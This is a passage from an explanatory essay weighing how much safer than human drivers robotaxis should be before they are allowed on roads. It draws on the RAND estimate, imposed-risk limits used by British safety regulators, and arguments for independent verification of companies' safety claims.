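The main argument against very high standards is that more people die in crashes while automated cars are kept off the roads. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner, and companies would learn faster from the extra driving.

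About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. By a rough calculation, if robotaxis did 1% of the country's driving and had 80% fewer deaths per mile, about 290 fewer people would die each year. Keeping those cars off the road until they had 95% fewer deaths per mile would therefore mean about 290 more deaths for each year of delay. If the cars had only 10% fewer deaths per mile, each year of delay would mean about 37 more deaths.

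RAND's estimate depends on people using the cars, but Shariff and colleagues found that only 11% would accept a ride at that level of safety. A series of crashes after an early launch could also put people off for years. Companies therefore have a practical reason to aim to be much safer than the average driver, even if matching the average would be good enough in theory.

The best argument for strictness is that robotaxis endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Passengers choose the ride and benefit from it, and the company earns the fare, but a road worker behind a line of cones gets nothing from the trip. Safety regulators already treat imposed risk more strictly in other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long used a yearly death risk of 1 in 1,000 as the rough limit for workers, but 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

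Defenders of robotaxis can reply that human drivers impose risks too, often for profit, as taxi and delivery companies do. Crashes on American roads kill about 1 person in 9,300 each year, slightly above the British limit for the public, though many of the dead were driving themselves. A pedestrian is also better off if a safer car replaces a more dangerous one, whoever makes money from it. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. According to Rafe and Das, a 2018 survey found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

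This reply works for overall risk, but profit still matters because it gives a company a reason to launch early and present its figures favourably. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers the most important ethical issue to be who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data. Demanding strong evidence is therefore easier to defend than demanding near-zero crashes. A regulator could let a robotaxi operate when it is clearly safer than human drivers, but require the company to let outsiders check its claims.

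Strictness also makes sense when a fault is known and the company can afford to fix it. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary of the Tianjin survey, sets out three levels of risk borrowed from industrial safety. A self-driving car less safe than a human driver would be unacceptable, one four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and one a hundred times as safe would be broadly acceptable. In British industrial safety, an operator must keep reducing a "tolerable" risk until further measures would cost far more than they were worth.

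A sensible standard for choosing a robotaxi depends on how the person would otherwise travel. A careful, sober driver gives up little safety by refusing a robotaxi that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Someone who is drunk or exhausted should take it rather than drive, even if it is sometimes slow or makes a clumsy turn.
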